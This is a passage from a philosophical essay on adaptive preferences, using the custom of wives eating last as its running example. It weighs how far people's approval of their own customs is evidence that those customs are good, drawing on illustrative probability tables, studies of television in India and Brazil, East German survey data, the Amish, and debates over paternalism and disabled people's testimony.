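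Rossi compares beliefs taught by the people whose power they justify to a referee's report written by the author of the paper under review. The author may be the paper's best critic, but an editor would be reckless to rely on him. Similarly, if a child learns in a family ruled by the father that father knows best, the belief is unreliable however sincerely everyone holds it. Researchers can sometimes trace where a belief came from. They can also check it against what social scientists know and, if it doesn't fit, look into its history. Rossi cites the stories about ethnic origins that the South African government used to defend apartheid. Historical and ethnographic evidence easily refuted those stories.

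Rossi concludes only that discrediting a story in this way removes one reason to support the institution it defends. It does not show that the institution is bad. He suggests, as a question for further research, that the support left after filtering should count because people who live under a power are best placed to understand its effects.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene think that realists should do without the filter. On their reading of Weber, rule that produces its own acceptance can still be legitimate if it matches the values of the ruled and they see that it does. Rossi replies that if rulers distort what people know about their society, nobody can tell a genuine political order from a successful conquest. This reply is strong if acceptance is supposed to be evidence. Rulers who match the values they instilled show that they are consistent, and perhaps that they are keeping the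 peace, but not that their subjects live well.

Rossi thinks beliefs that favour an arrangement become less trustworthy the more unequally it distributes power, and he accepts that this casts suspicion on many institutions, from states to families. But he does not say how reliable a belief's origin has to be. Without a threshold, critics could use his filter to set aside almost any approval they disliked.

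### A culture has no single author

Williams's principle requires a party whose power is the basic cause of the acceptance. Such a party is harder to identify in the village than in a state, where officials decide what goes into schoolbooks and the records may show why. Probably nobody decided that wives in the village should eat last. The woman learned the custom from her mother, who went short because of it and had learned it from her own mother, and her husband learned it at the same meals. The people who taught the custom therefore include those it harms most.

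Power still plays a part. The neighbours penalise women who refuse, older women have authority over younger ones, and husbands would probably suffer less than their wives for abandoning the custom. Rossi says in a note that he would extend the principle to power that isn't coercive, which would include praise and example as well as punishment. But then it is hard to tell how much of the wives' approval comes from the husbands' advantage and how much from the ordinary way children learn. Aytac deliberately leaves this problem aside. He allows that social norms and cultural patterns may dominate people without any particular person dominating them, but says this concerns a whole social order and not the state.

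Comparisons are also harder to make. If a government rewrites the schoolbooks, a researcher can compare people who went to school before and after the change. Nobody can compare the woman with a version of herself who grew up without any culture, because that version would have no opinions about meals, marriage or anything else. A version of her who grew up in another culture would have opinions, but the members of that culture would have shaped them.

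Newey's example of Boyle's law suggests looking for whether a belief depends on the truth of what is believed, instead of looking for an author. Pupils learn the law from teachers who also learned it from teachers. But if it were false, somebody's measurements would have contradicted it, and the textbooks would eventually have changed. So the pupils' belief depends indirectly on the law's truth, even if they never do the experiment.

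Some customs also change when their results are bad. If a village taught its children to sow in the wrong month, the harvest would fail, everyone would go hungry, and the village would probably change the date. So the villagers' confidence in their sowing date is fairly good evidence that the date is sensible, even though they all learned it from their parents. But the people harmed by the order of eating have the least say in changing it, and the harm comes slowly and looks like ordinary ill health. That custom could survive for centuries whether or not it did the village any good, so the villagers' confidence in it is much weaker evidence.

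### What one person's approval shows

People's approval of their culture is evidence that it serves them only to the extent that they are more likely to approve if it does than if it doesn't. This test is useful only if "serves them" means something other than "has their approval", such as that they are healthy, safe and able to do things they have reason to value.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that an observer knows nothing about a culture and starts from even odds that it is good or bad for its members. He believes that 95 per cent of people would approve of a good culture and 90 per cent would approve of a bad one. He can picture this as 200 cultures, half of them good, from each of which he questions one person:

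- In the 100 good cultures, 95 people approve and 5 dissent.
- In the 100 bad cultures, 90 people approve and 10 dissent.
- Of the 185 people who approve, 95 come from good cultures, which is about 51 per cent.
- Of the 15 people who dissent, 5 come from good cultures, which is about 33 per cent.

Hearing one person approve raises the observer's confidence that the culture is good from 50 per cent to about 51, while hearing one person dissent lowers it to about 33. Dissent is more informative because it is rarer and is twice as common in bad cultures as in good ones. But the observer will usually hear approval, and so will learn little from asking one person.

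The result depends on the gap between the two rates, as other invented figures show:

| Would approve of a good culture | Would approve of a bad culture | Probability that the culture is good after one approval | After one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 90% | 99% | 48% | 91% |

The sceptic's claim that approval shows nothing is true only in the first row. In the third row, people readily criticise a bad culture, so approval is considerable evidence that a culture is good. In the last row, people in bad cultures dare not complain and people in good ones complain freely, so approval is slight evidence that a culture is bad, and open complaint is very strong evidence that it is good.

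Williams's principle can be read as a reason to think that the second column is high. If the husbands' power would have secured their wives' approval anyway, the wives would approve of a bad custom almost as often as a good one. But under the principle, acceptance either counts or does not, whereas an observer can give approval a little weight or a lot. An observer who discounts the approval entirely also stays at the 50 per cent he started with, so he gains no reason to think that the culture is bad.

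The real rates of approval are hard to measure, because researchers would first have to agree which cultures are bad. Clear cases of harm offer some guidance. In the surveys of female genital cutting, about half of the women who had undergone it wanted it to stop. If 50 per cent of people approved of a harmful custom and 95 per cent approved of a good one, one person's approval would raise the probability that a custom is good from 50 to about 66 per cent. But campaigners had argued against cutting for decades before those surveys, and more women may well have approved of it before the campaigns began.

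### Why many approvals can show less than one

Many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If each approval favours a good culture by 95 to 90, ten independent approvals should raise the probability that the culture is good to 63 per cent, and a hundred to over 99. Approvals are independent if, once we know whether the culture is good, one person's answer gives no further clue to anyone else's. The answers of people who grew up together rarely meet this condition, because a shared upbringing can lead them to agree whether or not the culture is good.

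To see how much difference this makes, suppose that in 80 of every 100 cultures, good and bad alike, elders teach approval so thoroughly that everyone approves. In the other 20, people judge for themselves, and 75 per cent of them approve if the culture is good and 50 per cent if it is bad. Taken together, these invented figures again give 95 per cent approval in good cultures and 90 per cent in bad ones, so a single answer has the same value as before. But several answers do not:

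| Answers from one culture | Probability that it is good, treating answers as independent | Probability that it is good, allowing for shared teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 approves | 51% | 51% |
| 10 approve, none dissent | 63% | 50% |
| 100 approve, none dissent | over 99% | 50% |
| 7 approve, 3 dissent | 15% | 68% |

If people judge for themselves, ten of them will all approve only about 6 per cent of the time in a good culture and 0.1 per cent of the time in a bad one. An observer who finds ten out of ten approving has almost certainly found a place where everyone would approve whether the culture was good or bad, so he learns less from all ten than he did from the first person alone. Seven approvals and three dissents can only come from people who judge for themselves, and seven in ten is much closer to the 75 per cent who would approve of a good culture than to the 50 per cent who would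 approve of a bad one. So people's approval of their culture can be better evidence that it is good when some of them dissent than when none do.

These results depend on the assumption that thorough teaching is equally common in good and bad cultures. If bad customs need more defending, and so are taught more thoroughly, unanimous approval would count slightly against a culture. But some things, such as clean drinking water, are so plainly good that nearly everyone who judged for themselves would approve of them, so unanimous approval of those things need not be a sign of teaching.

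Further approvals of a custom add more evidence when they have different sources. A midwife who approves of the order of eating because she has weighed the village's mothers and children adds evidence that a tenth wife repeating her mother's words does not. People who know two ways of life may also add some. A neighbouring village that eats in the same order adds little if its founders came from the first village, but more if its people arrived at the custom separately. Even then, they may have done so because it suits their families, or because men had more power in both places.

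## What changes when people encounter alternatives

People who have lived in two different ways can compare them. John Stuart Mill built a test on this in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to explain how one pleasure can be better than another without being larger. If all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer one, and not because they feel a duty to, Mill counts that one as better. A fool may be satisfied with his life and think it better than Socrates' life, but Mill says the fool knows only his own side of the question.

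Mill compared pleasures by asking those who had experienced both, and people can use the same test on customs. Many outsiders suspect that a woman who eats last and gets small meals approves of this because she has never known anything else. They could not say this of a woman who had lived for years in a household where everyone ate together and who still thought wives should eat last. If experience of alternatives turns people against bad customs more often than against good ones, approval from people with that experience is better evidence that a custom is good than approval from people who have known only their own.

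Mill knew that some people who have experienced the higher pleasures settle for the lower ones. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies if a person's work and company don't feed it. Such people, he thought, turn to lower pleasures because they can get no others, or can no longer enjoy any others. This is close to what Elster named an adaptive preference more than a century later. But Mill's explanation also protects his ranking from criticism, because if a judge who knows both pleasures chooses the one he considers lower, he can say that she has lost her taste for the other. The test therefore needs some way to decide who is a competent judge before finding out which pleasure they prefer.

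### When television arrives

Most people who encounter another way of life sought it out, so they probably differed from their neighbours to begin with. Economists have therefore studied cases in which people encountered an alternative at a time they did not choose.

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India, using yearly interviews from 2001 to 2003 with 2,700 households in 180 villages in Bihar, Haryana, Goa, Tamil Nadu and Delhi. Cable had already reached 91 of the villages, 68 did not get it during those years, and 21 got it between interview rounds. Jensen and Oster compared changes in women's answers when cable arrived with changes in other women's answers over the same period. After cable arrived, women accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also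 reported more say in household matters and had fewer pregnancies.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, repeated the analysis with the same data and mostly got the same figures, but they looked more closely at what lay behind them. Interviewers had asked each woman about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. On average, cable reduced the number in which she found this acceptable by 0.16, and the change was uneven:

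| A husband may beat his wife if | Change in the share of women who agree, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| she cooks badly | −7.1 |
| she misuses household money | −5.4 |
| she neglects the children | −3.6 |
| she shows disrespect | −2.8 (could be chance) |
| he suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 (could be chance) |
| she leaves home without telling him | +1.6 (could be chance) |

The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations did not change. So if cable changed these women's minds, it led them to accept fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife, but not to reject beating altogether.

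Jensen and Oster described the question in the second row as being about a wife whose parents fail to provide the expected money or jewellery. Iversen and Palmer-Jones noticed that about 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu seemed to approve of beating for this reason, compared with only 3.1 per cent in a national survey. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misused household money, because the press was full of an alleged dowry murder in Tamil Nadu at the time. Without this question, the fall in tolerance is about a third smaller and only marginally significant.

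Cable made almost no difference to women without schooling, who were 54 per cent of the women in the survey. This is a more serious problem for the idea that seeing alternatives frees people from custom. The number of accepted reasons fell by 0.32 among women with some education, but by only about 0.06 among those with none. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. By Iversen and Palmer-Jones's counts, about 57 per cent of uneducated women watched television at least once a week in villages with cable, compared with 19 per cent in villages without it.

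It is also unclear whether all the women who reported more say had gained freedom. Women's say increased most clearly in decisions about major purchases. Iversen and Palmer-Jones draw on a 2005 study by Alaka Basu and Gayatri Koolwal, which distinguishes a traditional wife's responsibilities to her family from the freedom to do something for herself. A wife who buys the household's pots may have more work but no more freedom. Cable had no effect on whether women had a say in their own health care, although slightly more of them had money of their own to spend.

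Women may also have learned from television what to tell an interviewer. A woman who has learned that people in cities think it backward to beat a wife for bad cooking has a reason to say she agrees, whatever she thinks. The fall in pregnancies is harder to explain this way. But the changes appeared in the same year as cable television, which is fast for deeply held values. Iversen and Palmer-Jones worry that something else may have reached the villages at the same time. They also calculate that a study with only 21 newly connected villages has a high risk of finding effects that aren't there.

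### Soap operas and smaller families

Births are better evidence than interview answers, which people may give to please the interviewer. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used the spread of the television network Rede Globo to study fertility in Brazil, where most of the population watched its evening soap operas, or novelas. Globo's signal reached four of the 3,659 areas in the study in 1970 and 3,147 by 1991. Over the same decades, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.8 to 2.9, although the government had no policy of reducing births.

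The families in the novelas were much smaller than the families watching them. In 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72 per cent of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 per cent had one. The researchers used census records to find the years in which women had given birth, and compared areas before and after Globo's signal arrived. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the published estimate is that Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average. This is about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling, and accounts for roughly 7 per cent of the fall in births.

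Globo first reached the richer parts of Brazil, where birth rates were already lower. In an earlier version of the paper, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) report several checks on whether this explains the fall in births. Births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and a signal in a neighbouring area made no difference. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births, which suggests that the novelas mattered and not just television. The effect was strongest among women close in age to that year's leading characters. In areas with the signal, there was a 33 per cent chance that the 20 most popular names for new babies included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere.

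This is good evidence that the novelas changed what people did, but it leaves open whether they changed what women wanted. The effect was clear among women aged 25 to 44 and absent among younger ones, so women seem to have had their first children at the usual age and then stopped sooner. Some may have come to want fewer children. Others may always have wanted to stop at three and learned from the novelas that a respectable woman could, or found that their husbands had stopped objecting. In the last two cases, the women's own preferences stayed the same, and the novelas changed what they thought their neighbours or husbands would accept, much as the true figures did for the Saudi husbands.

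The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tried to separate these effects in Rwanda by randomly assigning communities to hear a year-long radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation program changed listeners' ideas of what others in their society did and approved of, and it made them more willing to disagree openly, but their personal beliefs changed little. If novelas work the same way, a custom can weaken quickly while many people's private opinions of it stay the same.

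### People who have lived under two systems

People who see another way of life on television still go on living their own, but East Germans had to live in a different society after 1990. They had spent up to 45 years under a communist government that controlled the economy and redistributed income extensively, then joined West Germany within a year of the Berlin Wall's fall. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used a large survey of German households to study whether the old system had shaped what people wanted from a government. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked how far the state should be responsible for people's financial security, for example in old age.

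East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, and the difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. The two groups were converging, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations. That now looks optimistic, because when Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added survey answers from 2017 in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, they found that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, were also more in favour of state support for families and the elderly if they had at least one parent from the East. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that their parents passed the preference on.

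East Germans were probably not just saying what was expected of them. Praising the state had been the safe answer before 1989, but by 1997 nobody could punish them for preferring private insurance. Their answers have other possible explanations. People in the East were poorer on average and had more to gain from redistribution, and older workers had the most trouble starting again in a market economy. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* also mentions indoctrination, such as schools that taught the virtues of communism.

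If East Germans' old options shaped their wants, the results show that such wants can outlast the options by decades. People may live with an alternative every day and still judge it by what they learned before. But by Mill's test, East Germans who were adults in 1990 are the competent judges, because they knew both systems, while few West Germans had ever lived under communism. These East Germans think the state should do more. The difference in age doesn't settle which reading is right, because older East Germans had more time to absorb the old system's teaching and also more experience of what it provided.

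The question was also narrow. Someone can want the state to guarantee pensions without wanting the secret police back, so the answers don't show whether respondents approved of East German life as a whole.

### Who supplies the alternative

People seldom see another way of life as it really is, because someone else chooses what they see and may have reasons for wanting them to like it. Brazil's military government favoured the television network Globo because it wanted to unify the country and control political information, and it subsidised credit so that more people could buy television sets. But many of the writers Globo hired opposed the government. La Ferrara and colleagues report that these writers used the plots of their novelas (soap operas) to criticise religious and traditional values and promote women's independence, and that the novelas also showed luxury goods and the families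 that could afford them.

Nobody seems to have meant the small families in Brazilian novelas as a message. A novela usually follows four or five households, and viewers would lose track of the characters if each had six children. But viewers still drew a lesson from the small families. In one study, a researcher gave Brazilian women photographs and drawings and asked them to put together a typical television family and a family of ordinary people. They made the television family small, rich and happy, and the ordinary family larger, poor and unhappy-looking.

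These women had seen small families only among people with money. A viewer who comes to prefer two children to six may therefore be comparing a comfortable flat in Rio de Janeiro with her own house, and a smaller family will not get her the flat. Her new preference could easily be sensible, since having fewer children leaves more money for each. But she did not learn this by comparing large and small families with the same income, and the parents who named their babies after heroines were presumably not weighing evidence.

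A preference isn't trustworthy merely because the person formed it after seeing an alternative. The old custom and the novela both shaped the viewer's wants, and neither was meant to inform her. She is still better off in one respect, because she now has two conflicting sources and can use something she learned from one to question the other, like the pupils who find errors in their teacher's answer sheet.

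### Those who leave and those who stay

Researchers often ask migrants what they think of the customs they left behind. Migrants know both lives, but they are not a fair sample of the people who grew up with the custom. Suppose that 20 of 100 women in a village dislike eating last and 80 approve of it. Fifteen of those who dislike it move to the city, as do five of those who approve. If city life changes nobody's mind, a researcher will find:

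- In the city, 15 of 20 women dislike the custom, or 75 per cent.
- In the village, 5 of 80 women dislike it, or about 6 per cent.

Someone reading the figures would conclude that moving to the city turned women against the custom, although it had no effect. The same error can occur in the other direction. Women who are unhappy in the city are more likely to come home, so a researcher who interviews returned migrants in the village will hear too many complaints about city life, and one who interviews migrants still in the city will hear too few.

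The television studies partly avoid this problem because a whole village or region received the signal at one time, whether or not a particular woman wanted it. But companies and governments have reasons for connecting some places before others. Comparisons of East and West Germany face a similar problem. Millions of people left the East for the West before the Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control had an extra reason to go. These departures could explain some of the later difference between East and West.

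### Judging one life with tastes formed by another

Even if chance decided who moved, the people who moved might change in ways that affect their judgment. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done so all say they love it and would never go back. But becoming vampires may have given them that enthusiasm, so you can't tell from it whether the change would be good for you as you are, and you can't tell by imagining the change either.

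Paul's more ordinary example is having a child, which also changed Pettigrew's Holt. Pettigrew trusts Holt's new preference because Holt paid close attention to the child, but Paul's argument raises the question of why Holt's opinion as a parent should overrule the one Holt had before. Holt may know more as a parent, but has also lost the tastes of someone who was happy without children.

Mill assumed that someone could know two pleasures and remain equally able to enjoy both. This may be true of poetry and card games, which a person can enjoy in the same week, but it is much less likely for ways of life that take years to learn. If a woman moves to the city at twenty and is asked at forty whether wives should eat last, she will answer after twenty years of living by city habits. She remembers the custom but may no longer feel the pride that went with it.

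One partial remedy is to ask people who have moved in opposite directions. If the only effect of moving were to give people a taste for wherever they end up, each group would prefer its new home. Other patterns would suggest something else:

| Moved from village to city | Moved from city to village | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the city | Prefer the city | The city is better for most people, whichever life they knew first |
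| Prefer the village | Prefer the village | The village is better for most people, whichever life they knew first |
| Prefer the city | Prefer the village | People come to like where they live, or each group chose what suited it |
| Prefer the village | Prefer the city | People keep the tastes they grew up with |

Only the first two patterns give much evidence about which life is better. East Germans alone can't provide the comparison, because they moved from communism to capitalism and hardly anyone moved the other way. Their preference for a strong state could fit the first half of either the second row or the last row.

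Paul's problem is less serious if the experience corrects a factual belief. The infibulated Sudanese women who thought that urinating normally took fifteen minutes would learn otherwise by living among women who had not been cut, without any change in their values. A mother who believes that an uncut girl will be barren can find out that she is wrong by meeting uncut women with children. If someone stops approving of a custom after learning such a fact, we have good reason to trust her later judgment over her earlier one. The case is harder if she learns no new facts and just stops admiring what she used to admire.

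### Meeting the alternative and going back

Some people see another way of life and return to their own. The best-known example is the Amish, a Christian community in North America whose members limit their use of modern technology, mostly leave school at about fourteen, and baptise people only when they are old enough to decide for themselves. Young people have more freedom from about sixteen until baptism, a period called *rumspringa*. Some only go to singing evenings with other Amish teenagers, while others buy phones, drive cars and drink alcohol. Most then ask for baptism, and researchers commonly estimate that well over four in five stay in the church.

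By Mill's test this looks like strong support for Amish life. The young people have seen the alternative, they are close to adulthood, and nobody can baptise them against their will. Their approval is better evidence than that of a group that hides the outside world from its children. But they see only part of the life they could choose outside. Most go on living with their parents, and a young man learns little from a few years of parties about working as an engineer or raising a family in a town. Someone who knew the outside world only from its parties could reasonably prefer a life with more purpose.

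An Amish person who has left school at fourteen will also find it hard to get well-paid work outside, so her alternative is poorer than the one other Americans have. Someone who leaves before baptism usually keeps some contact with her family, but moves away from nearly everyone she knows. Someone who leaves after baptism faces shunning, in which members may refuse to eat or do business with her. Like the gay man in the religious community, an Amish woman may be choosing between a life with her family and one without them. Her return shows that she prefers the life with her family, but not that she would prefer horses to cars, or a short education to a long one, if her family would love her equally either way.

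This argument for discounting her choice needs care, because it applies to almost everybody. A city lawyer who became Amish would also lose friends, income and the use of many of his skills, yet nobody concludes that his contentment with city life is worthless. Separation from one's family is a real loss, and a way of life that gives people close families has something in its favour. The evidence is weaker when the community makes leaving harder in order to keep its members. A daughter who moves away may miss her mother whatever the community does. But if the church tells her mother not to sit at the same table with her, the community has added a penalty, and some of those who stay may be staying to avoid it.

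It would be just as unfair to borrow Mill's argument and say that those who return were already incapable of enjoying anything else. Some may have been, but others may have understood the outside world well enough and disliked it.

### What a fair test would require

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether the custom of eating last deserves the approval it gets, and had more power over people's lives than anyone should have. They would first ask the village women in confidence how they rank the possible arrangements, including one in which they could eat a full plate without penalty, and what they believe about food and health. Chance, or something else unrelated to the women's wishes, would then determine which of them went to live elsewhere.

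The women who went would need to live in households with about the same income as their own, where husbands and wives ate together. Otherwise they might be judging wealth, as the viewers of the novelas did. They would have to stay long enough to learn what was bad about the arrangement as well as what was new, and to get to know people who liked it. Women from the other households would spend the same time in the village, so the researchers could compare moves in both directions.

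Afterwards every woman would choose where and how to live. Both going home and staying away would have to be easy, so she would keep her children, her income and her family's company whichever she chose. The researchers would watch what she did as well as ask her opinion, and would come back years later, since first impressions of a new life can be too good or too bad. They would also have to say beforehand which results would count in favour of the custom. They would learn nothing from the experiment if they treated every woman who gave up the small plate as liberated and every woman who went back to it as damaged.

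No one could run this test in full. Parents would be right to refuse it, and a woman can't be raised a second time with a different idea of a good wife. But parts of it happen without researchers. Some wives work for a few years in another region and come home with their own savings, and some brides marry into villages that divide food differently. Their opinions deserve more weight when they didn't move mainly to live differently and would lose little by saying the other way was better.

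## Whether outsiders may set aside what people say they want

Whether to believe people about what is good for them and whether to act against their wishes are separate questions. Suppose an observer has good reason to think that a woman approves of eating last only because she grew up with the custom. Her approval is then poor evidence that the custom is good for her, but that alone doesn't give him the right to interfere. Similarly, a doctor may think little of a patient's reasons for refusing an operation and still have to let her go home. Conversely, neighbours may stop a blacksmith from hammering at night even if he has tried several trades and is right that his own suits him best.

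### Having the last word

Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the last word. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. If a man wants to give up drinking and his brother pours away his whisky, the man lives more as he thinks he should, but his brother has made a decision that was the man's to make. A government does something similar when it forces citizens, without their agreement, to follow a policy that their own principles support.

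Enoch argues that if injustice shaped the woman's preference, overriding it threatens only her sovereignty, meaning her claim to the last word, and not her non-alienation. He thinks this weakens or even removes the most important objection to interference, and he admits that the conclusion sounds dangerous. He leaves for later work how much her sovereignty still weighs, and says only that we may perhaps need somewhat less reason to override it when non-alienation doesn't also count against interfering.

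There is a strong case for giving sovereignty a lot of weight. If others could take decisions away from people whenever injustice had shaped their preferences, the people society had wronged most would have the least control over their lives. Enoch says that calling a preference less than autonomous does not insult the person who holds it, because the fault lies in her circumstances. But taking the decision away from her would still reduce her control over her life, even if no one meant to insult her.

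Enoch sees two obstacles to interference besides the likelihood of failure and the difficulty of tracing a preference's history. A rule that protects people's choices has to be fairly general, so it will protect some choices that are not autonomous, and communities that disagree about justice may need to compromise to live in peace. He also points out that leaving people alone when in doubt, which some would call the safe course, is not always safe, since a malnourished pregnant woman is at risk while others wait.

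He thinks a state can often respond without interfering with her choice. By the time she decides whether to go hungry, the state has already failed to give her a decent range of options. It can try to prevent the injustice that leaves other women in the same position.

### Taking away the best of bad options

These arguments concern a woman whose preference has adapted. Suppose instead that she has kept her own ranking, and it looks like this:

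- eat her fill and keep her good name
- eat little and keep her good name
- eat her fill and lose her good name

The village offers her only her second and third choices. If an official orders every household to give wives a full share of food but does nothing about what the neighbours think, she gets her third choice instead of her second. She is better fed but, by her own ranking, worse off. Enoch holds that having only bad options does not make her choice less deserving of protection. Someone who picks the least bad option still shapes her own life in a way that someone who merely ends up with it does not.

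This does not help a defender of the custom because, as Enoch observes, people usually consent to one thing rather than another. The woman has accepted a small plate rather than disgrace, but she has not accepted a village that makes her choose between them.

Enoch also allows that fighting an oppressive system may require taking away some people's best option. For example, closing a dangerous brick kiln may be the only way to make its owner rebuild it, even though the women who work there lose their wages in the meantime. This does not justify the official's food order, because the order does not change the neighbours' penalties.

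### Prisoners and dupes

The official went wrong because he did not know how the woman ranked her options. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, argues that Western feminists make two opposite mistakes of this kind about women in other cultures. They may imagine a "prisoner of patriarchy", who follows a custom only because others force her to and feels about it exactly as a Western feminist would, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who believes everything she has been taught in her culture. Either way, they assume that all women in a culture respond alike.

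Narayan's main evidence is what women of the Pirzada community, Muslims in Delhi who practise seclusion, said about wearing the burqa. They were not dupes, since they complained that it made them giddy in hot weather and look like water buffaloes, and that they couldn't see properly and tripped into drains. They knew that seclusion had limited their schooling and their visits to relatives, and they called themselves "frogs in a well". But many also felt that the burqa was part of who they were and would have been more uncomfortable without it. Some enjoyed its practical advantages, such as being able to go out in a hurry without changing out of their housework clothes, or to tell their husbands they were going to the bazaar and go to the cinema, because their husbands would not recognise them in the street.

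Narayan explains these answers with Kandiyoti's idea of a bargain with patriarchy. She thinks the women are choosing a bundle of things, some of which they don't want, and they lack the power to choose only the parts they do. An outsider who treats the bundle as one thing will conclude that they want either all of it or none of it.

Observers can also overstate women's agency. *Rose-Tinted Patriarchy*, a blog post, argues that scholars have done this in trying to correct the colonial picture of passive women, and that it does not help anyone understand patriarchy. The cinema trips fit both accounts, since a woman who outwits her husband is plainly no dupe, but she has to deceive him to see a film. This is consistent with Narayan's view, since she asks feminists to notice both the constraints on women and the choices they make within them.

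By Elster's test, people who readily say what they dislike are more credible when they say what they value, so the complaints also give a reason to believe the women. If a Pirzada woman grumbles about the drains and then says that she wants to keep the burqa, a visitor has more reason to believe her than to believe a woman who praises everything.

Narayan is firmer than Enoch about what the state may do. She supports giving women more education, jobs and legal rights, and protecting them from people who force a custom on them. But she opposes laws against customs such as veiling. To show what enforcement would involve, she asks readers in the United States to imagine police who chase women wearing make-up, threaten them with arrest and manhandle them while they scrub their faces. She doubts that this is any less patriarchal than forcing women to veil.

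She also thinks that liberals ask too much when they require a choice to be fully autonomous before they respect it. For the purpose of limiting state coercion, she would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion by others. This would include choices made under strong social pressure, or when the person had only one morally acceptable option. By this standard, the state may not make the woman who eats last eat more if only her neighbours' disapproval stops her, but it could act against her husband if he beat her for taking a second helping.

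This disagreement is partly about words. Enoch asks how far a preference is the person's own, while Narayan asks when the state must not use force. They agree on most real cases, but Enoch's objections to force are partly practical and would weaken if a cheap, effective law were available. Narayan's standard would still rule that law out. It is also easier to apply, since an official need not trace the history of anybody's wishes. But it can't distinguish a woman who weighed the custom from one who never heard of another way to live, so it is little help in deciding whose approval to believe.

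### Disabled people's testimony

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about physical disability, raises a related objection. Many disabled people say they live well, and patients often rate their own health higher than the public would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), sceptics sometimes compare disabled people who say this to the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, and suspect that they value their lives only because disability has limited their options.

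Barnes thinks that dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives is often what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to believe someone less than they should. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh 2019) quotes Barnes's comparison with earlier common sense. In the 1950s most people thought it obvious that being gay was worse than being straight, and in the 1200s Europeans probably thought the same about being female rather than male. If the majority has so often misjudged other people's lives, its feeling that disability must be bad is weak evidence. Barnes's *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* also mentions doubts that the majority's intuitions offer much insight into a minority's well-being.

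Barnes also objects to how sceptics use the concept of adaptive preference. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Minority Body* explains that she considers the account associated with Sen and Nussbaum the most relevant one. On that account, an adaptive preference must be for something worse than the alternative, so sceptics who apply it to disability are assuming that disability is worse, which is the point in dispute. Barnes adds that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss a happy gay man or a woman who is glad to be a woman, and few sceptics about disability would accept that.

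Marsh thinks a sceptic can partly answer this by saying that she applies the reasoning only where a condition really is worse, and that being gay or female isn't. This would not persuade a disabled person, but the sceptic might still be reasonable to believe it privately. Marsh also tests Barnes's appeal to past mistakes about minorities by considering hermits. Many people doubt hermits who claim that wanting no company is just another way to live. If those mistakes are a reason to trust disabled people, they seem to be a reason to trust hermits too, though Barnes may not want to trust them.

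How far to trust testimony also depends on what the person claims. Marsh thinks that if a woman born deaf says she values being deaf, others should believe her, since she knows what she values. If she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never had, but so is a hearing man who is sure he would have been less happy if he had been born deaf. A claim that disabled people in general do as well as everyone else is weaker still, because whoever makes it is speaking for people who may disagree. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has brittle bones, has written that she does not hate her life but does hate her disability, since bones are not supposed to crack under the weight of a laptop.

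Surveys partly support both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2023 review by Avram Hiller found strong evidence that most people with disabilities live good lives. But most studies find that people with disabilities rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and much lower for certain disabilities. Hiller thinks discrimination does not explain the whole difference.

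How far outsiders can trust a person's endorsement of a custom depends on what she is claiming. A woman who eats last in her household can reliably report that she values her role. She is less reliable about whether she would have been unhappier in a household that ate together, and if she says the custom suits wives in general, her neighbours may disagree.

### The same test for everyone

Marsh's own objection is that the sceptics are inconsistent. People without disabilities also get used to bad things, such as illness, disappointment and the deaths of those they love, and most of them remain optimistic. If adaptation discredits a blind man's contentment, it should also make sighted people doubt their own. Marsh calls someone who doubts only the blind man "selectively skeptical".

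Outsiders who judge a foreign custom should therefore ask the same questions about their own. Suppose a visitor to the village often skips lunch to stay slim, though it leaves her hungry. She says this is her own choice, and would resent a villager who explained it away by her upbringing. The visitor could ask about both habits what would happen to a woman who gave them up, whether that woman has known others who live differently, who benefits, and how her health is affected. Her own answers may be less worrying, since plenty of her friends eat lunch without harming their reputations and she is not malnourished. Those differences are good reasons to worry more about the villager, but the unfamiliarity of the villager's custom is not.

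On another subject, such as how to care for the old, the villager's opinion might deserve more weight. She may have lived with old people and also have cousins who put their parents in a home, while the visitor has only known families who live apart. Symmetry requires the same test for both women, but the results can differ.

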